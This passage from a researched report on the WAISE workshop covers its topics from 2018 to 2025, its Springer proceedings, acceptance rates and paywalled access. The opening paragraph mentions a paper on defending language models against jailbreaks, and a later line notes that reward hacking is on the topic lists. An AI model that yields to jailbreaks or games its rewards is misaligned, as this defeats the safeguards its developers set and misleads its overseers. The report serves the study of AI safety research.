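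In a third paper, the language model is itself the source of danger. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) is about making language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The problem is closer to alignment than most of what WAISE accepted in 2019, because the developers are trying to change what the model is disposed to do. It is also a familiar engineering problem, since they want to fix a weakness in a finished product without rebuilding it.

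### Did WAISE move from alignment to certification?

The accepted papers support only part of this reading, although it fits the 2019 list, where value alignment is gone and certification is at the top. The table classifies the papers of 2018, 2019 and 2025 by their titles. Each paper counts once, though some could reasonably go in another row. The table leaves out the other six editions, whose papers could change the result.

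| Main subject, judged by title | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, human values or AGI | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Standards, certification, or arguments about what is safe enough | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Generative AI and language models | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other technical work, such as testing, monitoring and uncertainty | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 10 | 9 |

Ethics and values lost ground after the first year. All five papers in the top row come from two sessions in Västerås, and Turku had no such session. The subject appeared there in a poster on the Moral Machine, a project about the choices self-driving cars should make in unavoidable accidents. A 2025 paper instead examined the performance and ethics of a specific product, an AI system that predicts further illnesses in people with diabetes when some of their data are missing.

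However, even in its first year the workshop was mainly about technical safety and standards, not alignment. Twelve of the seventeen papers in 2018 were on those two subjects, although the call still invited work on value alignment and the trolley problem. Reward hacking has been on every known topic list but appears in none of the 36 titles. A topic list shows what the organisers were willing to consider, but the programme also depends on what people submit and what reviewers accept.

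The evidence for a move towards certification is weaker still. Three papers out of ten in 2019 is a larger share than two out of seventeen, but the numbers are tiny, and no title from 2025 is about standards or certification. If "assurance" means any work that gives grounds for confidence in a system, including tests and runtime monitors, most of the 2025 papers qualify, but so do most of those from 2018.

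Certification papers could also go to SASSUR, the workshop on assuring critical systems, which met on the same day in Stockholm. Its papers included an analysis of the requirements in the EU's AI regulation and part of a safety argument for automated driving. Both would have suited the topic that WAISE's organisers had put first in 2019.

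## How the papers are published in the Springer workshop volumes

Each year Springer publishes the papers from WAISE and the other SAFECOMP workshops in one volume of Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS), its series of conference proceedings. In 2025, for example, a certification paper from the SASSUR workshop appeared in the same book as the WAISE papers. Papers from the main conference go into a separate book.

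### From submission to book

Full papers at the first WAISE could be up to twelve pages long, which is still the usual limit at SAFECOMP workshops. For 2026, SAFECOMP required full workshop papers to be six to twelve pages, and the SASSUR workshop asked for short papers of six pages or full papers of up to twelve, including references. SASSUR also requires at least one author of each accepted paper to register and present it, or the paper is left out of the proceedings. WAISE probably has a similar rule.

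The rule of at least three reviewers per paper has lasted, and ERCIM News (2024) repeated it for all of that year's workshops. Review is single-blind, so reviewers know who wrote a paper but its authors do not know who reviewed it. This may help papers by well-known authors. Hiding authors' names might not change much at WAISE, since reviewers in a small field can often guess whose project they are reading about.

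The three-reviewer minimum was introduced when Springer began publishing the workshop proceedings. In SAFECOMP's 2018 programme, Schoitsch, the workshop chair, wrote that the workshops had become more attractive since they started producing their own LNCS proceedings, and that this had meant following Springer's guidelines on review. Schoitsch did not explain why they were more attractive. The most likely reason is that universities judge researchers partly by their refereed publications, and will pay more readily for a trip that produces one than for a trip to give a talk. Company engineers have less to gain from such publications. The programme has no figures from before the change, so the claim that the workshops became more attractive rests on Schoitsch's own experience, which included co-chairing DECSoS.

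The main conference put more effort into selecting its papers than WAISE did. Twenty of its reviewers met in Munich in April 2018 to discuss the submissions and make the final selection, while WAISE's timetable that year allowed thirteen days between the deadline and the decisions.

Springer usually publishes the workshop volume before the workshops meet. The 2018 e-book came out on 3 September, fifteen days before the first WAISE. The gap was eight days in 2019, twenty-five in 2020, thirteen in 2021 and six in 2023. Authors therefore defended papers that were already published and could use a debate panel's objections only in later papers, which is a drawback for workshops that invite unfinished work. Springer can publish a correction afterwards, as it did for a faulty figure in an ASSURE chapter from 2019, but only to fix errors.

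### The volumes from 2018 to 2025

WAISE and DECSoS have papers in all eight volumes. For each volume, the table lists the other workshops, the total submissions and acceptances across all workshops, and the number of WAISE papers.

| Year | LNCS volume | Other workshops | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | WAISE papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11094 | ASSURE, SASSUR, STRIVE | 73 | 49 | 67% | 17 |
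| 2019 | 11699 | ASSURE, SASSUR, STRIVE | 43 | 32 | 74% | 13 |
| 2020 | 12235 | DepDevOps, USDAI | 45 | 26 | 58% | Not established |
| 2021 | 12853 | DepDevOps, MAPSOD, USDAI | 34 | 26 | 76% | Not established |
| 2022 | 13415 | DepDevOps, SASSUR, SENSEI, USDAI | 27 | 23 | 85% | Not established |
| 2023 | 14182 | ASSURE, SASSUR, SENSEI, SRToITS | 49 | 35 | 71% | Not established |
| 2024 | 14989 | SASSUR, TOASTS | 64 | 36 | 56% | Not established |
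| 2025 | 15955 | CoC3CPS, SASSUR, SENSEI, SRToITS | 61 | 43 | 70% | 9 |

The DepDevOps workshop covered systems that engineers keep developing after deployment, and MAPSOD covered handling several concerns, such as safety and security, in one software design. SENSEI and TOASTS dealt with the links between safety and security. SRToITS covered intelligent transport, and CoC3CPS covered the joint design of communication, computing and control.

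The 49 papers of 2018 were 28 full papers and 21 short ones, according to Gallina, Skavhaug and colleagues (2018) in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*. The day's programme lists 17 papers for WAISE, 12 for DECSoS, 8 for ASSURE and 6 each for SASSUR and STRIVE. These also total 49, not counting Koopman's keynote and Terrier's talk, so all the papers on WAISE's programme seem to have been published in the book.

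*Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (Romanovsky, Troubitsyna and colleagues, 2019) lists thirteen WAISE chapters in its contents, although the 2019 programme in Turku had only ten papers in its sessions. The three posters account for the difference. One of them, on the Moral Machine, is among the chapters, so a WAISE poster could be published in the same way as a talk.

WAISE supplied 35% of the workshop papers in 2018, 38% in 2019 (counting two invited papers in the total) and 21% in 2025. The other workshops together had 32 papers in 2018 and 34 in 2025, so WAISE's share fell because WAISE shrank from seventeen papers to nine. Competition from newer AI workshops may be part of the reason, but without counts for 2020 to 2024 it is unclear when the decline happened or whether an edition in between was larger.

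Springer's own totals do not always agree. Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2021 Workshops*, report 26 accepted papers, but Springer's heading for the contents list gives 25. For 2020, the heading gives 31, while Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2020 Workshops*, report 26 regular papers and one invited paper. Some of these differences may arise because the headings count material other than accepted papers. The 2019 heading's total of 35, for example, includes the two invited papers and the correction.

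A workshop can also meet at SAFECOMP without appearing in the book. Seven workshops were listed for 2023, but *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2023 Workshops* (Guiochet, Tonetta and colleagues, 2023) includes papers from six. The 2025 book covers six of the eight workshops that met in Stockholm, omitting SafetyNXT and the Scandinavian Conference on System and Software Safety.

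It is unclear whether the 2026 volume has been published. SafeComp promised one in its invitation to workshop organisers, and if Springer kept to its usual timing, the book appeared before the workshops met on 22 September. But no public record of it has turned up, and its LNCS number and the number of WAISE papers in it are unknown.

### How selective are the workshops?

Over the eight years, the workshops accepted 270 of 396 submissions, or 68%. The main conference accepted 32% in both 2018 (20 of 63) and 2019 (21 of 65, according to SafeComp).

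These acceptance rates cover whole volumes, and WAISE's own rate is unknown for every year. However, the 2018 figures set a lower limit. The workshops rejected 24 papers in total that year, and even if all 24 had been submitted to WAISE, it would have accepted 17 of 41, or 41%. WAISE therefore accepted a larger share of submissions than the main conference in its first year. The same calculation for 2025 gives 9 of 27, or 33%, which is too close to the main conference's earlier rates to show which was more selective.

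The SAFECOMP workshops had their lowest acceptance rate in 2024, when they accepted 36 of 64 papers, or 56% (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*). Their highest was in 2022, when they accepted 23 of 27, or 85% (Trapp, Schoitsch and colleagues, 2022, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2022 Workshops*).

The number of submissions per workshop may explain much of this variation. In 2024 four workshops received 64 submissions, an average of sixteen each. In 2022 six workshops received 27, fewer than five each. In the other years too, acceptance rates were mostly higher when there were fewer submissions per workshop. Organisers have a day to fill however many papers arrive, and a committee that rejects three of five submissions has only two papers left to fill it. The high rate in 2022 may therefore reflect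 a shortage of papers more than a change in standards. These figures are averages, though, and a popular workshop could have been selective even in a year with few submissions overall.

The workshops have looser rules than the main conference, so a reviewer might reject an untested idea from the conference but accept it for a workshop because it deserves discussion. WAISE papers are refereed, but appearing in an LNCS volume does not mean that they met the main conference's standard, even though the workshop and conference volumes look much alike.

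### Who can read the papers

Most WAISE papers are behind a paywall. The library record for Guiochet's 2023 volume lists its access type as "Paid", and Springer's page for the 2018 book lists only one open-access chapter, "Boxing Clever" by Ashmore and Hill. "Boxing Clever" has an Open Government Licence, a British government licence for public-sector material that lets people copy and adapt the work if they acknowledge the source. Springer's pages for the 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023 volumes list no open-access chapters, though some individual chapters may be free.

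Springer has sometimes opened the books for a limited time. In 2020 SafeComp offered access to the conference and workshop volumes through its website, and SAFECOMP (2023) made the same offer for the Toulouse conference. This helps people following the conference that month but does little for an engineer who runs into a problem the papers address two years later.

Espinoza's other two workshops, SafeAI and AISafety, instead publish their proceedings on CEUR-WS, an online series for workshop papers that charges neither authors nor readers. AISafety is held with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Papers from both workshops can be read as soon as they appear and remain available years later.

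The difference in access matters more for WAISE than for a purely academic workshop, because WAISE set out to reach the people who build and certify machines. A small company or a national regulator is less likely than a university to subscribe to LNCS. A safety engineer at a company without a subscription can get the papers written for AI researchers more easily than those written for safety engineers.

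Springer's main advantage is the one Schoitsch described, refereed publication in an established series. The AI safety workshops SafeAI and AISafety attract authors without it, but they draw on much larger AI conferences and might have attracted authors with any publisher. To change publisher, WAISE would have to leave the shared book or persuade the other workshops to leave with it. No readership comparison is available to show how many readers the paywall keeps away.

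Authors can make their papers free to read by posting their own copies. Porter, Habli and Monkhouse (2018) put *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, written with John Bragg for the first WAISE, in White Rose Research Online, a repository shared by the universities of Leeds, Sheffield and York. Anyone may download or print it for private study, but the copyright holder keeps all other rights unless the record says otherwise, so it is less free to reuse than "Boxing Clever". Other authors use arXiv, a free server for research papers, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did with their work on jailbreaks. A reader without a subscription has to look for each paper separately, and the free copy may differ from the version in the book.
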